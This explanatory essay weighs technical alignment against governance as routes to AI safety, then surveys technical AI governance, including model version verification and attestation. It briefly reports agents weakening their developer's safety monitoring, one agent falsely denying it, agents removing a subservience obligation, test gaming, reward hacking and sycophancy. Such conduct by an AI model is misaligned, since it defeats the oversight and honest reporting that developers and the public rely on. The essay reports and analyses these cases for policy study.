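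Other counts rose much less. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that AI images and videos together increased by 14%, to 8,029. If both years' totals include videos in the same way, still images fell by about a third. Reports containing AI imagery rose 154%, from 193 to 491. All these figures count what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked. Still, they show that AI-made abuse videos went from almost nothing to a serious problem in one year, and that offenders may have been moving from images to video.

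The figure also provides little evidence about DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which make still images. Kamachee and colleagues, including Casper, present it as evidence that the same history is repeating with video. For the earlier period, they cite a rise in reports involving generative AI to an American clearing house for child exploitation, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. That count includes other offences, such as using AI to write grooming guides.

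Casper's main lesson still holds after these corrections. One company's safe model did not protect people from another company's unsafe one. OpenAI had shown four months earlier that a developer could filter its data, so technical knowledge was not the obstacle. A rule requiring Stability AI to do the same before release might have prevented much harm. Such a rule would also have few targets. When Kamachee and colleagues searched explicit Reddit forums for ten popular families of open-weight video models, two families accounted for about 86% of the results.

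The example also shows the limits of institutions. Making, possessing or sharing this material was already a crime in Britain, and no court can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. One of the two dominant model families, Wan, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which a British or American release rule might not reach. Casper accepts that the best available outcome resembles ordinary policing, in which the authorities keep removing material and prosecuting offenders indefinitely.

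The model's own behaviour also matters more than usual in this case. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child abuse imagery because it is wrong whatever the user plans to do with it, so a model needs no context to refuse. For fake images of adults, a model can't detect whether the person consented. Developers can still make models refuse all sexual imagery, a trade-off Narayanan and Kapoor think is worthwhile.

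Researchers can't yet make refusals last in downloadable models. Casper reports in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* that filtering the training data makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering, but that current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining. If a regulator required durable safeguards on open models, developers couldn't currently comply.

### Are alignment methods already good enough?

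The weakest premise is that alignment methods are probably good enough. Casper expressed this view in a reply to a comment on his essay. He means good enough for a developer that uses every available safeguard, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. But DALL-E 2 only generated images, while the agents that companies now sell work for hours, take many steps and have access to other people's computers.

In June 2026, Casper told Shapira that none of the 2025 failures he described involved an agent carrying out a complex task. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It published six in September, its first reports under a new disclosure policy, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more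 in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

Casper could fairly answer that this is more carelessness, because a company that takes months to notice a critical incident has poor monitoring, which is a failure of management. The 19 cases also do not establish a failure rate, since OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks its agents completed alongside them. This reply is weaker for two further cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, so these cases are quite different from a problem that researchers had understood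 since 2023.

Research at Anthropic gives a more direct reason for doubt. When Anthropic trained models on examples resembling a test for misbehaviour, the models did better on that test but no better on separate audits. The training had mainly made the test less useful for detecting problems. Models did improve in very different situations when Anthropic instead trained them on conversations in which the model advises people about ethical dilemmas, documents about the principles Anthropic wants models to follow, and stories about AIs behaving admirably.

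*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes another promising method, which is to train models on documents about a set of intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first, and the method substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. So researchers are still discovering fairly basic facts about how alignment training works. In a December 2026 piece on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape a model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

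Casper's premise is probably false for agents. For alignment to be good enough, a model has to behave well in situations its developer never tested, and a leading developer's own researchers report that models often don't. The rest of his argument still supports more work on institutions, but not less work on alignment, because a law that makes every company follow best practice can provide only as much safety as best practice does.

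One version of the institutions-first view doesn't need this premise. If nobody can reliably align the most capable agents, somebody has to stop companies from deploying them, and no training method will do that. Casper would welcome an international treaty to pause the development of superintelligence, and told Shapira that if he were dictator of the world, he would slow AI down tenfold. On this view, failures of alignment strengthen the case for acting through institutions first, though mainly to give the technical work more time.

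### Where the effort would go

Improving government capacity requires the fewest new tools. Technical standards for the EU's AI Act missed deadlines in April and August 2025 because the bodies that write them work slowly and by consensus. A smaller, expert-led process delivered the Code of Practice in under a year. In the United States, AI policy has to pass through seven House committees. Casper also wants higher taxes on AI companies and more liability for harm, which legislatures could impose without advances in machine learning.

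Sometimes the law holds up safety work. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, testers in Britain who checked whether a model could produce child abuse imagery risked committing a crime if it did. They already knew how to do the work and lacked only legal permission. In November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for approved testers.

Transparency depends much more on engineering. Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford points out that chatbot users cannot reliably tell which version of a model answered them. Companies can update a model silently or switch to a cheaper version at busy times. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* reports his argument that outside testing, incident investigations and compliance checks require a way to link behaviour to a particular version. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will achieve little if a company takes months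 to notice them, so disclosure laws depend on companies having good monitoring software.

Preparedness depends partly on new technical research. A hospital can rehearse working without its computers using methods it already has, but early warning of new attacks requires researchers who can build those attacks first, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Casper proposes redirecting some technical work as well as shifting effort towards institutions. He would halt research on making smarter-than-human systems follow their creators' goals, but not his own work on removing dangerous capabilities from models. His essay gives no figures for how researchers or donors currently divide their effort, so the claim that technical work gets too much of it is only an impression. Critics also reply that the two kinds of work aren't rivals. Krueger's narrower complaint is easier to accept. Almost all the technical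 work that safety researchers discuss is about the systems themselves, and he thinks much more of it should support governance.

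## The case that the two need each other

Krueger's complaint makes sense only if technical work and governance can help each other. Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, made a stronger claim in a comment on Casper's 2025 essay. He argued that humanity can avoid extinction by superintelligent AI only if nobody ever builds it, or if somebody comes up with adequate safety practices and the relevant people follow them. Byrnes thinks that never building it, inventing the practices and getting people to follow them are all very hard.

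He agreed with Casper that a catastrophe probably wouldn't come from people using the best safety practices of their time. But he didn't see this as a reason to neglect work on those practices, because they have to be developed before anyone can follow them.

Byrnes took his example from biology. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have a biosafety level from 1 to 4. At BSL-4, the level for viruses such as Ebola, staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply, and filters clean the air that leaves the building. Byrnes complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still studying potential pandemic viruses at BSL-2, with much lighter precautions. BSL-4 was still worth inventing. Byrnes wants some people to make the technology cheap and easy to use, and others to press laboratories to use it. He also wants people to argue against doing the most dangerous experiments at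 all, and to stop bioterrorists.

The analogy shows well how these jobs fit together. Cheaper containment equipment makes the campaigners' job easier, and when they succeed, more people use the equipment. The analogy is less helpful for judging whether adequate practices for superintelligence are possible, because the engineers who designed BSL-4 laboratories knew roughly what a virus could do and didn't have to contain something that might try to escape.

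Casper replied that he too was glad BSL-4 exists. He was speaking mainly to the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thinks focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies. The remaining disagreement is largely factual. Casper thinks alignment methods are probably good enough already, while Byrnes expects future AI to be much harder to align than today's.

### The argument in numbers

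Suppose somebody will eventually build superintelligence. Let b be the probability that adequate practices exist by then, and c the probability that everyone who matters follows them if they exist. A good outcome requires both, so its probability is b × c. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
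| Gain from raising b | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The same technical progress helps almost three times as much in a world that is likely to use it. Better governance also helps more when technical research is further along. Raising c from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 0.15 when b is 0.3, and 0.25 when b is 0.5. Assessed separately from the starting point, the two improvements add up to 0.21, but made together they add 0.31.

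Casper and Byrnes could accept this formula and still give opposite advice. Because it multiplies b and c, the same increase adds more when it is made to the lower number. If b were 0.9 and c were 0.2, which is roughly how Casper sees things, raising c by 0.1 would add 0.09 to the product, while raising b by 0.1 would add only 0.02. Byrnes would put b much lower, which would make raising c worth less.

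If a is the probability that nobody ever builds superintelligence, the chance of a good outcome becomes a + (1 − a)bc. When a is 0.5, every gain in the table is halved. A permanent ban raises a, so it is a substitute for research on safe practices, while a rule that makes developers follow those practices is a complement to it. A temporary pause may also be a complement, because it gives researchers more time to raise b.

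### When the product form fails

The formula can mislead because work on b often changes c. More companies will adopt a practice if it costs less, as in Christiano's model, so research can raise both b and c and be worth more than the table suggests.

Rivals' behaviour also affects c. If five developers each follow the practices with probability 0.95, independently of one another, the probability that all five do is 0.77. If each follows them with probability 0.8, it falls to 0.33. But real developers watch each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, c could stay high while everyone complies and fall quickly once one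 company stops. The experiment can't show how strong this effect would be in a real industry, where companies also face customers, courts and regulators.

In other cases multiplication is the wrong model. A phishing attack might fail because the chatbot refuses to write the email, or because a scanner blocks it. The attack succeeds only if both defences fail. If the chatbot refuses with probability b and the scanner independently blocks the email with probability c, the chance of stopping the attack is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c). Raising b from 0.3 to 0.5 then adds 0.14 when c is 0.3, but only 0.04 when c is 0.8. These defences are substitutes, because a better scanner reduces the benefit of improving the chatbot's refusals. Whether technical work and institutions are complements therefore depends partly on whether they are steps in one process or separate barriers.

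In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) raises a more basic problem. The formula needs "adequate practices" that are settled once and for all, and these may never exist. Großmann cites a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive AI system, whether it meets an alignment requirement on all possible inputs. He acknowledges that this is a worst-case result, and engineers can still verify narrower systems. BSL-4 laboratories also operate without a mathematical guarantee. His point about scale is stronger, because a system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each task has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million independent tasks.

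Großmann also argues that people's values change over time, partly because of AI itself, and that individually aligned systems can still do harm together. On this view, b × c leaves out some of what safety requires, and keeping b high takes continual work. Großmann concludes that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, not replace them.

The evidence suggests that b and c differ a lot between risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. It describes the science in child safety as comparatively mature. The main constraints there are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. For loss of control, the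 report's priorities still include evaluations that work when a model recognises that it is being tested, so the practices themselves are missing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report, but Casper was one of its three lead writers, so its agreement with him about incentives isn't independent support.

### Steinhardt's case for technology that drives governance

Jacob Steinhardt describes how technical work can raise c in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, an essay on his blog, Bounded Regret. He argues that in climate policy, food safety and the response to Covid-19, technology repeatedly drove governance by making problems measurable and good behaviour cheap.

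Steinhardt's clearest example of measurement is methane, an invisible greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites. Infrared satellite imaging revealed the leaks and linked them to particular operators, who then came under pressure to repair them. Steinhardt credits this with leading to European rules on methane from imported fossil fuels.

Another measuring tool is the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car drives in place while the machine simulates road resistance. It let regulators give every car model the same repeatable test, and Steinhardt writes that this made America's fuel-economy standards possible. A government can't easily fine a manufacturer for missing a target if the results vary from test to test.

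Steinhardt's example of lower costs is pasteurisation, which kills germs in milk by heating it. Subsidised milk depots first showed there was a market for safe milk, and commercial investment then made the process cheaper. Once safe milk was cheap, governments could require it without making milk too expensive for families. Steinhardt credits mandatory pasteurisation with a large fall in typhoid outbreaks.

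Research on car crashes independently supports the idea that measurement changes what companies do, though it concerns a different test from Steinhardt's. In an MIT doctoral thesis, Wu (2022) found that deaths fell after American car safety testing adopted a dummy for side impacts. But manufacturers had improved what the test measured, so the benefits went disproportionately to people whose bodies resembled the dummy.

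Chassis dynamometer tests later failed in a similar way, though the evasion was more deliberate. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Regulators can use a measurement to enforce a rule, but companies can also use it to work out exactly where to cheat.

Steinhardt thinks AI governance lacks comparable tools. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and he reads California's SB 53 as creating similar expectations. But without evaluations that others can reproduce, developers largely decide how to measure their own systems, and regulators can't easily compare the results. Good evaluations also take a lot of work. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, often spends several person-months on a single set of tests. Steinhardt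 wants researchers to automate more of this and to build tools that let auditors examine a model without exposing confidential details.

He goes further and tells people with strong technical skills that building such tools is currently the most useful thing they can do. He argues that technical staff at AI companies have to follow their leaders' commercial priorities, and that technical people who move into politics give up their main advantage. His historical cases show that measurement and lower costs can matter a great deal, but they don't show how the returns on this work compare with the returns on alignment research or lobbying. Steinhardt also has a stake in the answer. He teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and runs Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds technology for understanding AI systems, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* profile.

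### Was political will the real constraint?

The same histories could also be read as showing that politics mattered most, since in both cases a usable technology existed well before the rule. Louis Pasteur developed his heating process in the 1860s, but Chicago, the first large American city to require pasteurised milk, did so only in 1908. Engineers had been using dynamometers for decades when Congress passed the fuel-economy standards in 1975, soon after an oil embargo had made petrol scarce.

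Steinhardt's choice of cases adds to this difficulty, because he mostly discusses technologies that led to successful policies. He describes the Keeling curve, a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that began in 1958, as part of the foundation of modern climate policy, but global emissions kept rising for decades afterward.

These histories suggest that a good measurement can go unused for a long time. The delays don't show that technology was unimportant, though. Early pasteurisation was expensive and unfamiliar, and cheaper equipment probably weakened the dairies' resistance to a law.

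Some campaigners think the same thing is happening with AI. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. He designed a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI to tell them, so he too has a stake in his explanation. A reader commenting on *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical* suggests a different political obstacle. The reader argues that governance systems have often failed because some groups rejected the authority behind the standards, and that more accurate audits wouldn't have changed that.

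Steinhardt replies to part of this in advance, arguing that political will is not the only bottleneck because voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI. He is probably right about places that have passed laws. The European Commission, for example, can already fine AI companies, and now needs reliable evidence to decide whether to do so. His argument is weaker for measures that no legislature has adopted, such as a ban on superintelligence. Better tools might make a ban look more practical, but its supporters would still need to win the votes to pass it.

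Of his two mechanisms, better measurement mostly complements governance, but lower costs can substitute for it. Wind and solar power became so cheap that many buyers chose them for commercial reasons, which reduced the need for climate laws, although government subsidies had helped lower the price. If rigorous tests of AI agents became equally attractive to developers, a law requiring them would matter less.

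### Is the split in the subject or among the people?

Even if the two kinds of work belong together, the people who do them may rarely collaborate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for a similar division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, and mapped which authors had written papers together.

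Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics research. Their abstract says that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields, but their detailed results describe authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1% of those chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few authors having very many collaborators, and has little to do with a divide between safety and ethics.

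Their comparison of distances is more informative. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. This is evidence of a real but moderate separation. Ethics researchers were also poorly connected to each other, with only 15.0% of pairs linked within five steps.

The 83.1% figure probably leaves out many of the people who work on both sides. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. These two percentages give exactly 83.1% if every collaboration counted is between people on one side or the other. So Roytburg and Miller seem to have either excluded people with mixed records or assigned each of them to one side.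 Counting them as a link between the two sides would make the field look much less divided.

A larger limitation is that dividing papers into safety and ethics doesn't divide them into technical work and governance. Ethics research includes mathematical work on bias, and safety research includes papers on arms races. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and their ethics keywords included "AI governance" and "AI regulation". A paper about regulating catastrophic risks could count as ethics or as mixed, while a technical paper on biased face recognition would count as ethics, so their results don't measure how far apart machine-learning engineers and governance researchers are.

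Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They used a language model to rate how seriously each of 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and checked some of the ratings themselves. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to work on a problem the two fields share while taking their disagreements seriously. But "disengaged" is a broad label that would normally include a paper about making image classifiers more reliable, even if its authors had no reason to discuss ethics.

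The same study found that the problems studied in safety and ethics overlap more than the two fields' citations of each other suggest. Both fields work on explaining models' decisions, on flawed benchmarks and on weak governance. On governance, ethics researchers are more interested in liability and accountability, and safety researchers in whether systems are reliable throughout their use. The overlap suggests that, at least between safety and ethics, some of the separation comes from how research is organised and not from the problems themselves.

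The evidence on how the field splits between technical safety and governance is mostly anecdotal. Byrnes told Casper that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of also talks about governance. Casper answered that he was judging the community by what people do, not what they say. Byrnes replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had left technical alignment for governance. He also guessed that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, steers about as many people towards governance and public outreach as towards technical work. Byrnes added that if Casper defines the community as people who do technical alignment, it is circular to complain that its members do technical alignment.

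### What "false dichotomy" can mean

People who call the division a false dichotomy may only mean that the categories overlap. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* describes technical projects whose main purpose is to strengthen rules and agreements, such as hardware that would make limits on AI enforceable. These projects belong to both categories, but they don't show that technical research in general helps governance. For example, software for tracking chips is useful to a regulator whether or not anyone finds a better way to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests.

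A different claim is that both kinds of work are necessary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 report, described technical solutions as "necessary but not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. Byrnes's argument also supports this claim, unless nobody ever builds superintelligence. But a donor can't use the claim to decide where to send the next dollar, because two things can both be necessary without more of one making the other more valuable. People need both food and air, for example, but having plenty of air doesn't make extra food more valuable to them.

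The claim that matters to the donor is that the two are complements, each raising the value of the other, and it is the hardest of these claims to establish. It holds in the b × c example and probably for measurements that a regulator has the power to act on. It fails for separate barriers, such as the chatbot and the email scanner, and for a permanent ban. Studies of who collaborates with whom can't settle it, because two fields can be complements even if their members rarely work together. Car makers and road builders rarely do, but cars are worth much more in a country with good roads.

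## Technical AI governance as a research field

A donor who wants technical work that complements governance can fund research designed for that purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) calls this field technical AI governance and defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI.

They describe three uses for the field. It can identify where governments need to act. For example, someone who tracks progress in video generation can warn about deepfakes before they spread. It can also help governments choose between policies, such as requiring companies to register their models or to publish details about them, when the better choice depends on technical facts. Finally, it can improve the options by providing ways to enforce a rule or comply with it.

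In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a talk at a Washington conference, Lennart Heim divides the field in much the same way. He started by plotting how much computing power developers used to train AI systems. The amount was doubling every six months, and he concluded that policymakers might want to do something about it. He described this kind of work as really basic because it only involves tracking the trend, not judging whether it is good.

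### The grid

Reuel and colleagues organize the field's problems by six capacities, which are things that governments, auditors and others need to be able to do, and four targets: data, compute, models and deployment. Four of the capacities apply to each target separately, which makes a grid of 16 cells. The other two, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring, apply across all the targets. The paper gives 101 example research questions across these categories.

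| Capacity | What it covers | One open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Judging what systems can do and what harm they cause | Removing illegal images from a public dataset without showing criminals where to find them |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data | Letting auditors search private training data without giving them a copy |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Proving that a developer trained a model on the dataset it showed the auditor |
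| Security | Preventing theft, tampering and misuse | Splitting control of a model so that no partner can run it alone |
| Operationalization | Turning aims and laws into technical requirements | Deciding which calculations count towards a legal threshold for training compute |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following the industry and its effects | Recording incidents that never reach the news |

These problems are harder than they look. The image dataset LAION-5B, for instance, is a list of web addresses, so anyone who compares the list before and after a clean-up can see which addresses the owners deleted. A method for deleting entries secretly would prevent this, but dishonest developers could use it to hide other changes to their data.

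Proving what data a model was trained on is difficult because a developer can show the auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one. Reuel and colleagues describe a protocol that addresses this, but it can miss small additions of harmful data, and the developer has to disclose its data, weights and code to the verifier. Partners who want to share control of a model could encrypt it so that using it requires everyone's key. The best encrypted methods Reuel and colleagues found made a model about 100 times slower.

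### Following one rule through the grid

Safety tests are of little use to a regulator without a rule that the model on the market must be the model that was tested. A vehicle inspector can read the number stamped on a car's chassis, but most people use a leading AI model through a company's servers and see only its answers, which makes it hard to check which model they are using.

Bucknall warned that a company could update a model silently or switch to a cheaper version at busy times, and either would break this rule unnoticed. The cheaper versions he had in mind are quantized, meaning they store the weights less precisely, which can change a model's answers. According to the summary of his talk in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, a company can also route requests between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Bucknall compared the situation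 to the early internet, where a computer could put a false return address on the data it sent. Similarly, the company fills in the version name that comes back with a model's answer, and the user has to take it on trust.

The first step is operationalization, which here means deciding what counts as the same model. Besides its weights, a chatbot has a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), filters that block some questions and answers, and often a search tool. A company can change any of these without changing the weights. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, complain that laws and codes refer to "material" or "substantial" changes but rarely specify how much a system's behaviour must change to count. They propose requiring a new evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documents after a smaller drift in behaviour, and a log entry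 after a change to a component such as a filter.

Graded duties like these make more sense than the literal rule, which would sometimes make users less safe. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The company restored the earlier version within four days, which the rule would allow if OpenAI had tested that version. But if the company had written a new filter to fix the problem, the rule would have barred its release until someone retested the whole system.

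For assessment, the rule requires test reports to name the exact version tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also request, and some of its results for dangerous capabilities were still the highest scores from several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request a version dated 7 August 2025. The report doesn't say whether that version produced the results.

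Outsiders also need enough access to repeat the tests. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that either ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could include benchmarking. Cohere had the highest percentage score for transparency and also one of the clearest bans.

The rule fails completely on verification, since none of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering them was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek's own release notes list ten different versions offered under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. Abraham scored the companies alone, though Bucknall appears to have audited the evidence afterwards. The scores measure what companies disclose publicly, so a company with a low score may keep perfect records internally.

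Dated version names don't solve the problem either. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a code that OpenAI attached to answers to identify the set-up that produced them. Over two months they collected 69,600 codes from six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account each time. The steadiest name, a version dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one came with only 18.8% of the answers. An auditor therefore can't rely on the code to identify a particular model. The variation doesn't prove that the model changed, because OpenAI has never said exactly what the code covers, and new hardware or server software might alter it. OpenAI has since marked the code as obsolete.

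Ecosystem monitoring matters because companies other than a model's developer often sell it too. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so its customers get a different system from OpenAI's own. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which runs the same model, does not. Ristea and Mavroudis write that when regulators investigated Grok for producing sexualised images of minors, it remained unclear which version had made the images and which was supposed to fix the problem.

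### From disclosure to proof

The easiest fix would be for companies to publish a log of changes and name the tested version in every safety report. The hosting company Replicate goes further and labels each version with a hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files do. This shows that precise labels are practical, but users still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

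Outsiders can also check whether a model has changed by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers over time. This behavioural fingerprinting needs no help from the company and will probably catch careless changes eventually. But Ristea and Mavroudis point out that if a company recognises the questions, it can tune a new version to answer them like the old one.

Cryptographic attestation gives much stronger evidence. It relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can prove what software is running inside them. In the scheme Reuel and colleagues describe, a developer loads its entire system, including filters, into these sealed areas. When the auditor finishes testing, the chips issue a certificate for that exact system, and the auditor files it in a public registry. Later, each answer to a user can come with its own certificate, which won't match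 the registered one if the developer has changed anything in the system. The user's software could then display a warning, as browsers do for insecure websites.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a verification meeting organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, explains why companies don't already do this for their largest models. The models take up several terabytes of memory, too much for most current versions of the technology. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chips have limited protection against physical attacks.

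An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a user check that a company did a calculation correctly without seeing the weights. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. Auditors could also rerun a sample of questions and compare the answers. This is hard because the same model can give different answers to the same question, partly because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. In June 2026, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showed that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly.

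The workshop summary says that proving a model's version is feasible with current methods, which is probably true of smaller models but optimistic for the largest. It also notes that companies have their own reason to want such proof, because it would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. If commercial demand is strong enough, this technical tool may spread without a law requiring it.

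All these methods show only that two systems are the same, so even a perfect certificate doesn't show that the auditor's tests were good. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no independent party can recompute a model and look for a mismatch, so a model that someone tampered with during training could still have a valid certificate.

### Where the field ends

Reuel and colleagues exclude technical work that directly improves the safety, performance or robustness of AI systems, even though they think it is highly relevant to governance. In a footnote, however, they include such work where it supports governance. They also acknowledge that their security problems are close to AI safety, and two of those problems show how hard the exclusion is to maintain.

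One is tamper resistance, which Reuel and colleagues describe as the problem of building a model that people can retrain for harmless purposes but not for harmful ones. They count this as governance because it would give policymakers another option, allowing more models to be released openly with less risk of misuse. But the work means changing a model so that it stays safe, which technical safety researchers also do. Casper, whose research on tamper resistance was discussed earlier as a technical safeguard, is a co-author of the paper.

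The other is machine unlearning, which means removing something from a model after training. It could let a court order a company to remove private or copyrighted material from a model without destroying the model. Safety researchers want the same methods to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen. Reuel and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned something in English still knows it in other languages. Much the same experiment would answer that question for a privacy lawyer and a biosecurity researcher.

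The definition therefore sorts projects by their purpose, and one project can have two purposes. Because some work belongs to both technical AI governance and technical safety research, it is unwise to count their funding or staff separately. Technical AI governance is still a field in its own right, much as forensic chemistry is. Forensic chemists use ordinary chemistry, but their evidence has to withstand challenges in court, so they keep careful records of who has handled each sample. Technical AI governance similarly has to convince people who don't trust the developer. A developer can adopt a tamper-resistance method because it seems to help, but a regulator who wants to require tamper resistance also needs a test that shows whether a particular model has enough of it.

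By this standard, verification has the strongest claim to be a separate subject and security has the weakest. In practice, technical AI governance already includes some technical safety work. Soder and Wei's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* gives evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples of the field's work, and a safeguard usually makes a system safer directly. In September 2026, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a report on reward hacking, a standard alignment problem in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

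### Is it a field in its own right?

An established field usually has its own questions, methods, meetings, employers and training. Of these, technical AI governance most clearly has its own questions. One of the 101 questions in the catalogue is how to verify that a company has deployed the same version of a model that auditors examined. Neither a lawyer nor a machine-learning engineer would normally take responsibility for answering it. MIRI's team has asked whether developers could evade limits on computing power by spreading training across many sites, and how anyone could check that a country had stopped forbidden AI research.

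Technical AI governance borrows most of its methods from other fields. Reuel and colleagues provide a reading guide for people from seven backgrounds, including cryptography, hardware engineering and statistics. MIRI's publications range from detecting hidden training runs to the US Constitution's limits on AI licensing. Finance has a similar mix in "regtech", which helps banks comply with rules, and "suptech", which helps supervisors enforce them.

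Meetings on technical AI governance are growing in number but are still fairly new. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2025 and another in Seoul in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers from its own team at the Seoul workshop. Soder and Wei, who organised that workshop, wrote that the field still lacked a consistent, dedicated venue. A separate event, TAIG's *2026 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance*, was scheduled for late November in Hong Kong.

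The first Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference attracted over 150 people to Washington in April 2025, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), and the second attracted over 200 there in March 2026. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the verification workshop that May. Many of the Washington attendees were policymakers, and some people probably went to more than one event, so attendance is a poor measure of how many people work in the field full-time. Heim remembers the field as a niche four or five years before his talk.

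Technical AI governance now offers paid jobs. MIRI has its team, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute employ technical staff, and the workshop summary lists RAND and two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, as hiring people to build prototype verification systems. It also lists research grants and an incubator for new organisations, but the only sum it mentions is a $10,000 honorarium for successful proposals. Nobody seems to have published a total for the field's staff or funding.

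Training is the weakest evidence that technical AI governance is a research field. The summary advertises a week-long hackathon in Cambridge, which may be a good introduction but can't replace a degree. Most people still seem to learn an older discipline first and then apply it to AI policy. Technical AI governance looks like a young speciality with its own research problems and tools borrowed from other fields. That is enough reason for a donor to fund it separately, but not to treat it as independent of safety research.

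### Objections to the field

Critics of "techno-solutionism" object to treating a social or political problem as if a technical fix were enough. Watermarking, which adds a hidden signal to a picture or text to mark it as made by AI, is a good example. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, recalls that policymakers were very keen on watermarks before anyone knew whether they could survive deliberate attempts to remove them. A user can often remove a text watermark by rewording the text. Bucknall also thought that people had skipped the more basic question of what they wanted watermarks to achieve.

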